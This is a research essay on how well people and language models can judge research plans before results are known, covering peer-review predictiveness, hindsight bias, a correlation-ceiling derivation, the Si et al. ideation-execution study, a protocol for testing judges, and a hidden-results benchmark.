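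Customers also don't have to accept hard cases. Someone who orders a program that stops can reject one that might not and ask for another. A funder could likewise reject any proposal whose value is unclear. This would keep out many bad proposals, but the funder would lose more than the customer does. The customer needs only one program that stops, and an obvious one will do. Proposals differ greatly in value, and some of the best may be hard to judge in advance, so the funder could end up rejecting them.

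A stronger reply is that faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. A security hole in a program may take weeks to discover, yet others can quickly confirm it once they are shown it. One commenter who looked at results from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour reports that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when someone pointed them out. If research plans are similar, a model could search them for faults and a person could confirm what it finds.

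This would help with many faults. A person can confirm that a plan gives the rival method fewer training examples, or that somebody has already published the idea. The reviewer built by Vats and colleagues often raised the second objection correctly. But if the model predicts that the method will gain only two points, a person can't confirm that by rereading the plan. Another commenter adds that confirming a reported fault is much easier than confirming that no faults remain.

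When people can't settle a dispute about code by reading it, they can run the code and see whether the attack works. Running an experiment is likewise a good check on a plan, much better than a second opinion. However, it tests only the plans that somebody runs, and it uses up the money and time that the judge was meant to save.

### Judging before the answer arrives

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measured score improved. In normal science, such as biology, they check whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they can test its further predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the long-term future, they mostly have to think and argue. Carlsmith considers people's record of evaluating normal science fairly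 strong. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where disagreements are common and persistent.

His definition of conceptual research depends on which tests are available when the work is judged. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because others could check its mathematics and predictions. Forecasting counts because the answer isn't available when someone has to evaluate the forecast, even though events may eventually show who was right.

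By this definition, choosing an experiment is often conceptual work even when the experiment is ordinary science. The group studying lost arithmetic will have a score in a few weeks, but when it chooses a plan, it has mainly arguments and earlier results to go on. Carlsmith lists deciding which empirical projects to prioritise as one use of conceptual work, and he also treats research taste and the choice of experiments as part of empirical science. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the results come too late to inform each choice, but a researcher who makes many such choices and sees the results can learn from them.

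Yudkowsky's doubts, as Christiano reports them, concern proposals for which waiting to see the results could be disastrous. Christiano answers that researchers can learn a lot from experiments first, for example by studying small models of alignment failures. But he concedes that they won't get clear evidence from reality about which analogies are right, and he expects them to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. So he is optimistic about checking research but doubts whether experiments will show people what to work on.

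According to a comment in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, selecting the strategies that look most promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. Leike accepts that people can push any measure of research quality too far, but thinks that some measures will remain useful for a while. How long probably depends on how strongly people select on them. A laboratory that ranks a dozen plans from its own staff is less likely to be fooled than one that has a model write 10,000 plans and runs only the highest-scoring one.

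In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. If they are right, a judge trained to agree with experts about directions would also learn the experts' mistakes.

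Bowkis and colleagues draw part of their evidence from history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium thought to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Physics progressed anyway, because scientists kept testing and revising their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues add that this correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A few famous mistakes can't show how often scientists judge badly. But the history does weaken the argument that a field's success shows its scientists judge research directions well, since a field can succeed by abandoning bad directions quickly, without being good at spotting them in advance.

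Carlsmith gives the most useful reply to these objections by distinguishing between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A laboratory that can't tell whether a forecast is correct can still check how often the forecaster has been right before. For AI, he suggests hiding recent events from a model and asking it to predict them. A laboratory could test an AI judge of experimental plans the same way, by asking it to predict results published after its training data ends. A good record would give the laboratory a reason to trust judgments it can't check individually, provided the record comes from predicting results and not from scoring finished papers.

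### Comparing instead of scoring

A funder only needs to know whether a proposal is better than the alternatives, not exactly how good it is. Comparing is often easier than scoring. Two reviewers may disagree about what deserves a 6 but agree about which of two papers is stronger. Leike's point about phones is also about comparison, since shoppers compare one phone with another. Wei includes the ability to rank answers among his conditions for easy training.

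Comparing two plans helps most when they share unknowns. If nobody knows how hard a benchmark is, it is hard to predict that one method will score 93%. But the benchmark's difficulty affects both methods, so a judge may still predict which will do better. Comparison doesn't remove unknowns that affect only one plan, such as a hidden flaw in one method. It also doesn't help much when the plans have different aims, such as fixing a loss of arithmetic ability and studying its causes.

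### Measuring the gap in language models

Machine-learning researchers have given the generator-verifier gap a precise meaning. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study whether a model can improve by selecting among its own answers. The model answers each question several times and then scores those answers. The researchers keep the answers with high scores and compare them with the full set. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

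gap = average quality of the kept answers − average quality of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and keeps 50, of which 35 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model chose at random, the expected gap would be zero. If it kept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap would be negative.

This is narrower than the everyday claim that judging is easier than producing. It measures how much a judge improves a particular set of candidates, which is also what a laboratory wants to know about a selection filter.

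Some of their results are on GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems. They report relative gaps, which rescale the gains, so the figures aren't percentage points of accuracy. The models below are all from the Qwen-1.5 family and differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In one method the model only labelled answers as correct or incorrect, and in the other it reasoned before giving a score.

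| Model size | Relative gap, simple label | Relative gap, reasoning and a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | −1.62% | −0.01% |
| 7 billion | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 14 billion | −6.09% | 1.69% |
| 32 billion | −2.30% | 1.84% |
| 72 billion | 4.61% | 2.47% |

With simple labels, selection made the answers worse for three of these five models, including two of the larger ones. Having the models reason first gave smaller but steadier gains. These models are old, and newer ones may check their work more reliably. Still, a model that can produce an answer can't necessarily judge it usefully, and how researchers ask for the judgment can determine whether selection helps or hurts.

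*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the gap between judging and producing for factual knowledge. It cites *Weaver*, in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues try to shrink the gap by using more computing power for verification.

School mathematics and factual questions are unlike the choice of a research problem, because testers give the model the question and can mark its answers against known solutions. The same definition could apply to research, with plans in place of answers and the merit of the results in place of accuracy. To measure the gap, a laboratory would again have to run the rejected plans as well as the chosen ones. To measure it for the choice of a question, the laboratory would also need a way to compare the value of answers to different questions.

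### A ceiling for judges of plans

Simple algebra shows how much the missing results could matter. Suppose that a finished paper's merit, M, is the sum of a part V that is visible in the plan and a part R that only the results reveal:

M = V + R

V might reflect the importance of the question and the soundness of the design, while R reflects what the experiment finds. We assume that V and R are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread, and we scale M so that its variance is 1. The visible part, V, then has variance s, which is its share of the total, and R has variance 1 − s.

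A judge who reads only the plan gives it a score, J. Since the judge has no information about R, J is independent of R. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and here all of the covariance between score and merit comes from the visible part:

Cov(J, M) = Cov(J, V) + Cov(J, R) = Cov(J, V)

To turn a covariance into a correlation, we divide it by both standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. M has a standard deviation of 1 and V has one of √s, so:

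Corr(J, M) = √s × Corr(J, V)

A correlation can't be higher than 1, so the judge's correlation with merit can't be higher than √s. If s is 0.2, the maximum is about 0.45. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the visible part would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with merit.

The same judge's ratings could have a correlation of 1 with merit on finished papers, where both parts are visible, even though their correlation with merit on plans is at most 0.45.

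A laboratory that chose between two judges by their record on finished papers could even pick the one that can't judge plans. Suppose one judge looks only at R, the part that the results reveal. With s still at 0.2, this judge's scores have a correlation with merit of √0.8, or about 0.89, on finished papers, but the judge has no skill on plans. Another judge looks only at V and reaches 0.45 on both.

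Comparing plans in pairs doesn't remove the ceiling. If V and R both follow bell curves and the pairs are random, the highest possible pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Share of merit's variance visible in the plan | Highest correlation | Highest pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 85% |

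The 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true share will differ between fields and between batches of plans. A batch that includes obviously hopeless plans has a lot of visible variation. If researchers remove those plans, the variance of V might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 while the variance of R stays at 0.8. The visible share would then fall to 0.1/0.9, or 11%, and the ceiling would drop from 0.45 to 0.33.

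The model's biggest omission is knowledge of similar past work, which makes results partly predictable. A judge who knows of ten earlier attempts to preserve old skills by mixing in old examples has some idea of what an eleventh will find. If such knowledge predicts another 30% of the variance in merit, the ceiling rises to √0.5, or 0.71. A language model might have an advantage because it has read more papers than any person could, although it will have read fewer reports of failures than of successes.

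V and R may also be related, since a well-designed experiment may be more likely to produce a clear result. The plan then gives some information about R. The argument still works if we replace V with the best possible forecast of merit from the plan and everything the judge knows. The ceiling is then the square root of the share of variance in merit that this forecast explains. This ceiling applies to people as well as language models, but it is higher for a judge who knows more.

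The calculation also assumes a list of plans and one scale of merit, so it doesn't cover questions that nobody has listed. And it treats the results as hidden until the project ends, but a laboratory can often see some of them early. If a one-day pilot revealed a quarter of the variance in R, the share available to the judge would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the ceiling from 0.45 to 0.63. A laboratory whose judge is already close to the ceiling would gain more from pilots like this than from a better judge.

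## Comparing reviewers' scores before and after the results are known

Real judges may fall well short of the ceiling on how well anyone can judge a plan. Conferences and funding agencies keep their reviewers' scores, so researchers can check years later how well the scores predicted what happened to the work.

### Conference scores and later citations

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, when they were its programme chairs. Seven years later, they counted the papers' citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying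 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Part of this contrast arises because accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If scores and citations followed bell curves, with the same relationship throughout, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three quarters would imply about 0.15 in the top quarter. The measured 0.05 is lower than that, but its standard error is about 0.05, so chance could nearly explain the difference. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) interprets the same data more favourably, concluding that reviewers predict long-term impact better than chance but with a lot of room for improvement.

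The quality score was not meant to forecast citations, but the 2014 reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Those answers predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which may also attract more citations. If so, confidence predicted citations because it reflected how clearly the papers were written rather than how reviewers judged the research.

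These reviewers had read the results and only had to predict how other people would respond, but they still missed a lot. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two separate committees reviewed the same papers, about a tenth of the submissions, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflects opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Such opinions are unlikely to predict much.

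### Grant scores and later output

Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, so their task is closer to a laboratory's when it chooses what to research. The largest study of their foresight, according to the research blog Nintil, is by the economists Li and Agha (2015). They followed more than 130,000 project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

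The adjustments matter because a panel sees who is applying as well as what they propose. A panel that just favoured successful scientists would seem to have foresight, because those scientists tend to keep succeeding. But adjusting for the applicants' records and backgrounds only reduced the difference in citations from about 20% to 15%, so the panels apparently learned something from the proposals themselves. The economist Lars Lefgren takes the result to mean that grant reviewers "do on average have a clue" (Science News, *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

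Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variance in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

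The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of 291 is about 44 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a panel's score would explain less than 1% of the variance. An agency that funds thousands of grants might value 15% more citations. But a laboratory choosing between two good plans would gain very little from scores that predict so weakly, because luck and other factors the scores miss would usually matter more.

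Fang and colleagues also suggest that part of the correlation could be an artifact of timing. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became more selective, so more recent grants would have both better scores and more citations even if the panels had no skill. This is a fair objection to their own calculation, which doesn't adjust for the year, but it has much less force against Li and Agha, who compared grants from the same year.

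Neither analysis shows what the rejected proposals would have produced. Most were never carried out in the form the panel saw, and comparing funded researchers with unfunded ones would mix up the panel's foresight with the effect of the money. Looking only at funded grants can also mislead. NIH officials funded about 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data despite scores worse than 50, and among these grants, worse scores went with more citations. The officials probably had good reasons for choosing those particular proposals, so the pattern doesn't show that bad scores predict good research. Nobody knows how the other proposals with such scores would have turned out.

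A lottery would help in comparing reviewers' scores with results. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that NIH then fund some of them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council, they note, already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes. *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery on similar grounds. Supporters of lotteries mainly want to save reviewers' time and avoid false precision. But if an agency recorded its scores before the draw, it would also learn whether the higher-scoring applications in the lottery did better, though it would learn nothing about the 80% that were excluded.

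### What knowing the result does to a judgment

Reviewers of a finished paper know how the experiment turned out, and this affects more than their opinion of the result. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) told people how an event had ended and asked how likely that ending had been. Being told an ending made people rate it as more likely, whether or not it had really happened. It also changed which background facts they considered relevant. They were largely unaware of this effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

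Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same bias when people considered the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were interested in the complaint that a study was not worth running because its results were predictable. A reviewer who makes this complaint may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would have predicted the result. Experienced reviewers may also overestimate how well they could choose among research plans, because the successes among the papers they have read seem obvious in hindsight.

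Results can also distort judgment more directly. Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish two effects of learning an outcome. It can change how likely the outcome seems to have been, and it can change someone's opinion of the decision even when they already know the odds. Suppose the group studying lost arithmetic had run its experiment and found no gain. A reviewer might decide that the method was always likely to fail, or she might accept that the odds were good and still think less of the group for trying it.

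EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from an association of science editors, summarises a randomised trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a manuscript about a made-up clinical trial, which differed only in whether they reported a difference between the treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with a positive finding. The researchers had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive one and 0.85 in the other, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Reviewers also scored the methods section of the positive version higher, at 8.24 compared with 7.53, though the two sections were identical.

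*Publication Prejudices* describes an older experiment in which 75 journal reviewers read manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. It reports that the reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theories, and that they agreed poorly with one another.

Reviewers' scores for a paper's methods depend partly on its results, which makes it harder to use old reviews to train a model to judge research plans. Discarding the reviewers' comments on the results and keeping only their scores for the methods would not fix this. A model trained on those scores could learn to infer the quality of a method from whether it worked, which it couldn't do for a plan because a plan has no results yet.

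### Forty-three ideas, before and after

The most direct evidence comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, for which Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas regardless of their scores. The ideas came from their earlier study in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Brown reports in *The Novelty Problem* that 79 experts in that earlier study scored the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

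For the follow-up, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea on one of their preferred topics. Nineteen got an idea from a human and 24 got one from the model. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper of at least four pages. Then 58 expert reviewers read the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from, and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

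One group of reviewers gave scores before execution and another gave them after, using four of the same measures, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The first group scored how effective they expected the method to be, and the second scored how effective it had been.

| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Change | Model ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
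| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the human ideas did on all four measures. They led on every measure before execution and trailed on every one afterwards. However, the reversal may be due to chance. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences after execution was statistically significant. When they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not on novelty. The first analysis is the better guide, because we learn a lot about a project from five reviews of it, but much less about human or model ideas in general. So the study gives good evidence that the model's lead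 disappeared, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

A fall in average scores doesn't necessarily make a judge useless. If reviewers overrated every plan by two points, they would still rank the plans correctly. What matters more for a filter is whether the plans with higher scores became the projects with higher scores, and here the appendix has the more troubling figures. These are the correlations between the scores before and after execution:

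| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Model ideas (24) | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

Within each group, experts' scores for a plan barely predicted other experts' scores for the finished project, with most correlations close to zero. The model ideas rated most exciting even tended to become the less exciting projects.

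But the samples are too small to show that expert reviewers have no foresight. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation in overall scores runs from about −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas and from −0.48 to 0.32 for model ideas, so a true correlation of 0.3 would fit both groups. The negative correlation for excitement could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09.

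Disagreement among reviewers also lowers these correlations. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees' scores for the same finished papers correlated at only 0.55. If the panels in this study were about equally consistent, even a perfect match between the merit of a plan and the merit of the project would show up as a correlation of about 0.55, and a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.22. The figures in the table should therefore be compared with 0.55, not 1. They are still low, but a laboratory could probably improve on them by asking more people to score each plan.

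The separate correlations also leave out one way a filter could go wrong. The model's ideas scored about a point higher than the human ones before execution, but that advantage disappeared afterwards. A laboratory that mixed the two and kept the highest-scoring plans would have kept mostly the model's. If ideas from one source look more impressive on paper, a judge can do harm in a mixed batch even if it ranks the ideas from each source tolerably well.

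### What the first reviewers missed

The written comments help explain the change. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea for reducing bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that it was quite possible the method would do nothing and teach them nothing. This leaves open the most important question, which is whether the method works. After execution, nearly all the reviewers considered the measured performance, and it often determined their scores. A method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low score because it was barely better than a basic instruction to be empathetic.

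The later reviewers also criticised things that were visible in the plans, or could have been, such as missing comparisons with well-known methods, unusual choices of metric and heavy computing requirements. The people carrying out the ideas found further faults of this kind. One of the model's plans relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another used two datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed. A third proposed a comparison method that can't run on models whose internals are hidden.

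These faults and the disappointing results call for different remedies. A reviewer with a checklist could have found out that a dataset doesn't exist, but couldn't have looked up how a method would perform. Some of the gap between the two sets of scores therefore comes from careless reading of the plans, not from the difficulty of predicting results. A language model with access to a search engine might be quite good at this sort of checking.

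### Other explanations for the drop

Extreme scores tend to be partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest scorers and measures them again should expect a drop, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, and the model ideas that people carried out had an average novelty score of 5.78, compared with 5.64 for the model's ideas in the first study. Regression to the mean might therefore explain around a tenth of a point of the drop in novelty, which was more than a full point. It would be a much bigger problem for a laboratory that ran only its top-scoring plans, because if scores have almost no correlation with results, those plans should turn out about average.

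Weak execution is harder to rule out. *IdeaScientist* (2026) raises it as a general problem with judging ideas by their results. People spent an average of 94 hours on the model's ideas and 113 on the human ones. But they reported knowing the topics of the model's ideas slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. If the work had been poor in general, the human ideas' scores should have fallen too, and on three of the four measures they didn't.

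The faithfulness scores leave some doubt, because some plans are harder to carry out faithfully within a budget. Six of the model's ideas called for human evaluations, which the researchers carrying out the ideas replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. In one case, an early reviewer was excited by the prospect of judgments from native speakers of many languages, and a later reviewer complained that they were missing. None of the human ideas needed this change. When Si and colleagues excluded these six ideas, the drops in score were slightly larger, with the overall score falling by 2.01. Needing too much time or money is also a fault in an idea, at least for a group that asked for something it could finish in three months.

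The records are also incomplete because only 43 of the 66 people who began the work finished. Si and colleagues ended one project because the idea was too vague, and the other dropouts gave personal reasons. People may be more likely to quit for personal reasons when a project is going badly. If so, the worst ideas may be missing from the final scores, though this would not obviously favour either group.

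The two rounds also used different reviewers and slightly different forms. In the second, reviewers had to judge the project as a four-page conference paper, which may explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. A stricter form should lower both groups' scores by a similar amount, so it doesn't easily explain why the model's ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ones. But the new form could matter if it led reviewers to mark down the particular weaknesses of the model's ideas. For example, reviewers who are asked about baselines and metrics will penalise plans that were vague about them.

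The drop in novelty scores is the strangest result, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails, and the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps the second group of reviewers recognised earlier work more easily once they saw the method written up in detail, or the disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else, as finding no effect did for the orthopaedic reviewers. Changes in novelty and overall scores correlated at 0.81, which fits the second explanation but would also fit the first if reviewers care a lot about novelty. If hindsight did lower the later scores, some of the apparent error in the first scores is actually error in the later ones.

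I would read these objections differently if the experiment had covered other kinds of research. It covered only NLP, and only prompting techniques, which are ways of wording a language model's instructions. These techniques are easy to test and often produce small gains. Experts may be better at judging plans in fields where a theory narrows down what can happen.

### What has changed since

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the study's finding about the quality of machine-written ideas is dated. Newer models may propose better ideas or describe the ideas' weaknesses more frankly. The finding about the reviewers is less dated, because the correlations were weak for human ideas too, and the experts who would score a plan today are much like those in the study.

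No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Recent papers still rely on the original. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites it as its most direct motivation but does not claim that its own proposals would do better when someone carries them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses it as a case study of how one research question leads to another.

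In the closest newer work, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models replace the human researchers. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas, then wrote and ran the code for them. A large share of the ideas ran successfully, more of them for the two Claude models than for GPT-5. Each model's best idea beat the starting method, though the best of 50 can be good even when a typical one is poor. This automation makes it much easier to find out which ideas work, but the comparison includes no expert scores from before the experiments, so it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the results.

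Other researchers look for substitutes that don't require experiments. *HindSight* (2026) scores machine-written ideas by whether they resemble influential papers that appeared later. Ideas that a language-model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). This fits the suspicion that judges mistake unusual wording for originality. However, the test is biased against original ideas, because even a good idea won't match any later paper if nobody else had it.

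*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares an automated judge of novelty with experts' ratings of 98 NLP proposals and finds a correlation of about 0.39. This doesn't show that the judge can predict how projects will turn out, because the experts' ratings aren't known to predict that either. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' novelty scores for plans had almost no correlation with other experts' novelty scores for the finished projects.

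### A protocol for testing a judge of plans

A laboratory can adapt this design to test its own judge, whether the judge is a person, a panel or a language model.

1. Collect a batch of plans like those the judge will have to choose among. Put them in a common format and remove the names of the people or models that wrote them. Don't weed out the unpromising ones unless the laboratory would always do so before using the judge.
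2. Have the judge score every plan, and store the scores where nobody can change them. The essay *Hindsight bias* gives the reason: "You have to write down your predictions in advance." It helps to ask for separate scores for the importance of the question, the soundness of the design and the expected result.
3. Have a second judge of the same kind score the plans independently. Two judges who can't agree on the plans are unlikely to predict the results, and the size of their disagreement shows how much of a weak correlation is due to noise.
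4. Choose the plans to carry out by lot. The scores must play no part, and the people doing the work shouldn't know them.
5. Fix a budget for each plan, allow only changes that leave the central method alone, and record each one. Keep the plans that fail in the analysis. If half the low-scoring plans never produce a working experiment, dropping them would hide the judge's best predictions.
6. Have new reviewers score the finished projects without knowing who proposed them or how the plans scored. Record the measured results separately, since reviewers' opinions of a finished project also suffer from hindsight.
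7. Calculate the correlation between the scores for the plans and each measure of the outcome, with an interval around it. Do this within each source of ideas as well as for the whole batch. Then compare the plans the judge would have chosen with the average of the random sample, which is what the laboratory would have got without a judge.

The main obstacle is the number of projects. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% level of significance, a laboratory would need roughly this many:

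| True correlation between scores and outcomes | Projects to carry out |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

By the same calculation, the groups of 19 and 24 ideas in the study by Si and colleagues were large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 and 0.55 or more, respectively. At the rates they paid, 43 projects of 103 hours each cost about $114,000 and the reviews about $9,000, excluding computing costs. Testing for a correlation of 0.3 would cost about twice as much. Coding agents could reduce the cost considerably if someone checks that they ran the experiments they report. A laboratory that already runs many small experiments can spread the cost by reserving a few places in each month's schedule for randomly chosen plans and accumulating the results until there are enough to evaluate the judge.

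## Testing a judge on experiments that have not been run

Running dozens of projects to test one judge is expensive. A tester can instead take some of the many thousands of experiments with published results, hide those results, show the judge only the methods, and ask which performed better. This works for the narrowest kind of research choice, where the goal is fixed and the judge only has to predict which method will score higher.

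### Turning results tables into a test

Wen and colleagues built a test like this from papers at conferences on machine learning, language, computer vision and robotics. A language model read each paper's results tables and extracted the goal, the methods and their scores. It then described each method in a standard format, following instructions to leave out the results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model based its description of each rival on the paper that introduced it.

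A pair of methods was included only if both were compared on at least three benchmarks, and the label is the method that won on more of them. Suppose a paper compared selected and random training examples on five benchmarks, and the selected ones won on four. The label would be the selected examples, even if they won by only a tenth of a point each time.

Extracting this automatically causes mistakes, such as treating a higher score as better on a measure where lower is better. Students therefore checked the test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels they found wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

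The judge must also have no access to the results. Every test pair includes at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. Testing a newer model requires new pairs, because a model from 2026 was probably trained on many of the papers.

The finished collection has 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training. GPT-4.1's test score rose from about 52% to 77% after further training on which method had won in the older pairs. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45% to 54%. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%, perhaps because the explanations it learned from were its own and often unsound.

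### What counts as guessing

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. That may be too harsh, because under the both-orders rule, which they applied, fresh guesses score only 25%, while consistent but uninformed choices score 50%. A score of 52% could come from judges with very different levels of skill, as these invented results for 100 pairs show:

| Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Answer changes with the order | Score under the both-orders rule | Expected score with one order |
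|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 52 | 28 | 20 | 52% | 62% |
| 52 | 8 | 40 | 52% | 72% |

We can't tell which row is closest to GPT-4.1 without knowing how often its answers changed with the order. Some of its improvement after training may have come from more consistent answers rather than better predictions. The final 77% is still impressive, because a judge's expected score with one order is at least as high as its score under the rule.

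An untrained model can also score far below 25%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan report that a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 3.6% on one set of pairs before training. It was almost certainly choosing by position, which always counts as wrong under this rule.

### Experts who agreed with one another

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the test pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each answer. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The both-orders rule applied only to the system, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 35% to 63% for the researchers and 50% to 77% for the system,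 so the researchers may have had some skill and the system's lead may be partly luck.

Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this to NeurIPS in 2021, where reviewers agreed on 75.8% of decisions. A laboratory that judged its panel by agreement might have trusted these experts, even though their majority vote was right only about half the time.

The agreement was also weaker than it sounds, because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority. If five people tossed coins, each would match the majority about 69% of the time. The experts still shared some opinions, but these didn't help them predict the results. One such opinion was apparently a preference for mathematically complex methods, which often misled them when the complex method was worse.

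Wen and colleagues also report that human accuracy rises to 60% if they count only the best expert on each topic. But they picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69%. The comparison is rough because the experts didn't answer independently, but the 60% is no evidence that any of them could predict results.

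### Can the judge tell which method is new?

New methods seldom get published if they lose to the baselines, the existing methods they are compared with. A judge could therefore score well just by recognizing which method is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs compare a paper's own method with a baseline.

They did check whether the system favoured newer methods. They removed dates from the descriptions and compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer method won, pairs where the older one won, and pairs where the two appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar in all three groups. A judge that always picked the newer method would have been right every time in the first group and wrong every time in the second, so a preference for newer methods can't explain most of the 77%.

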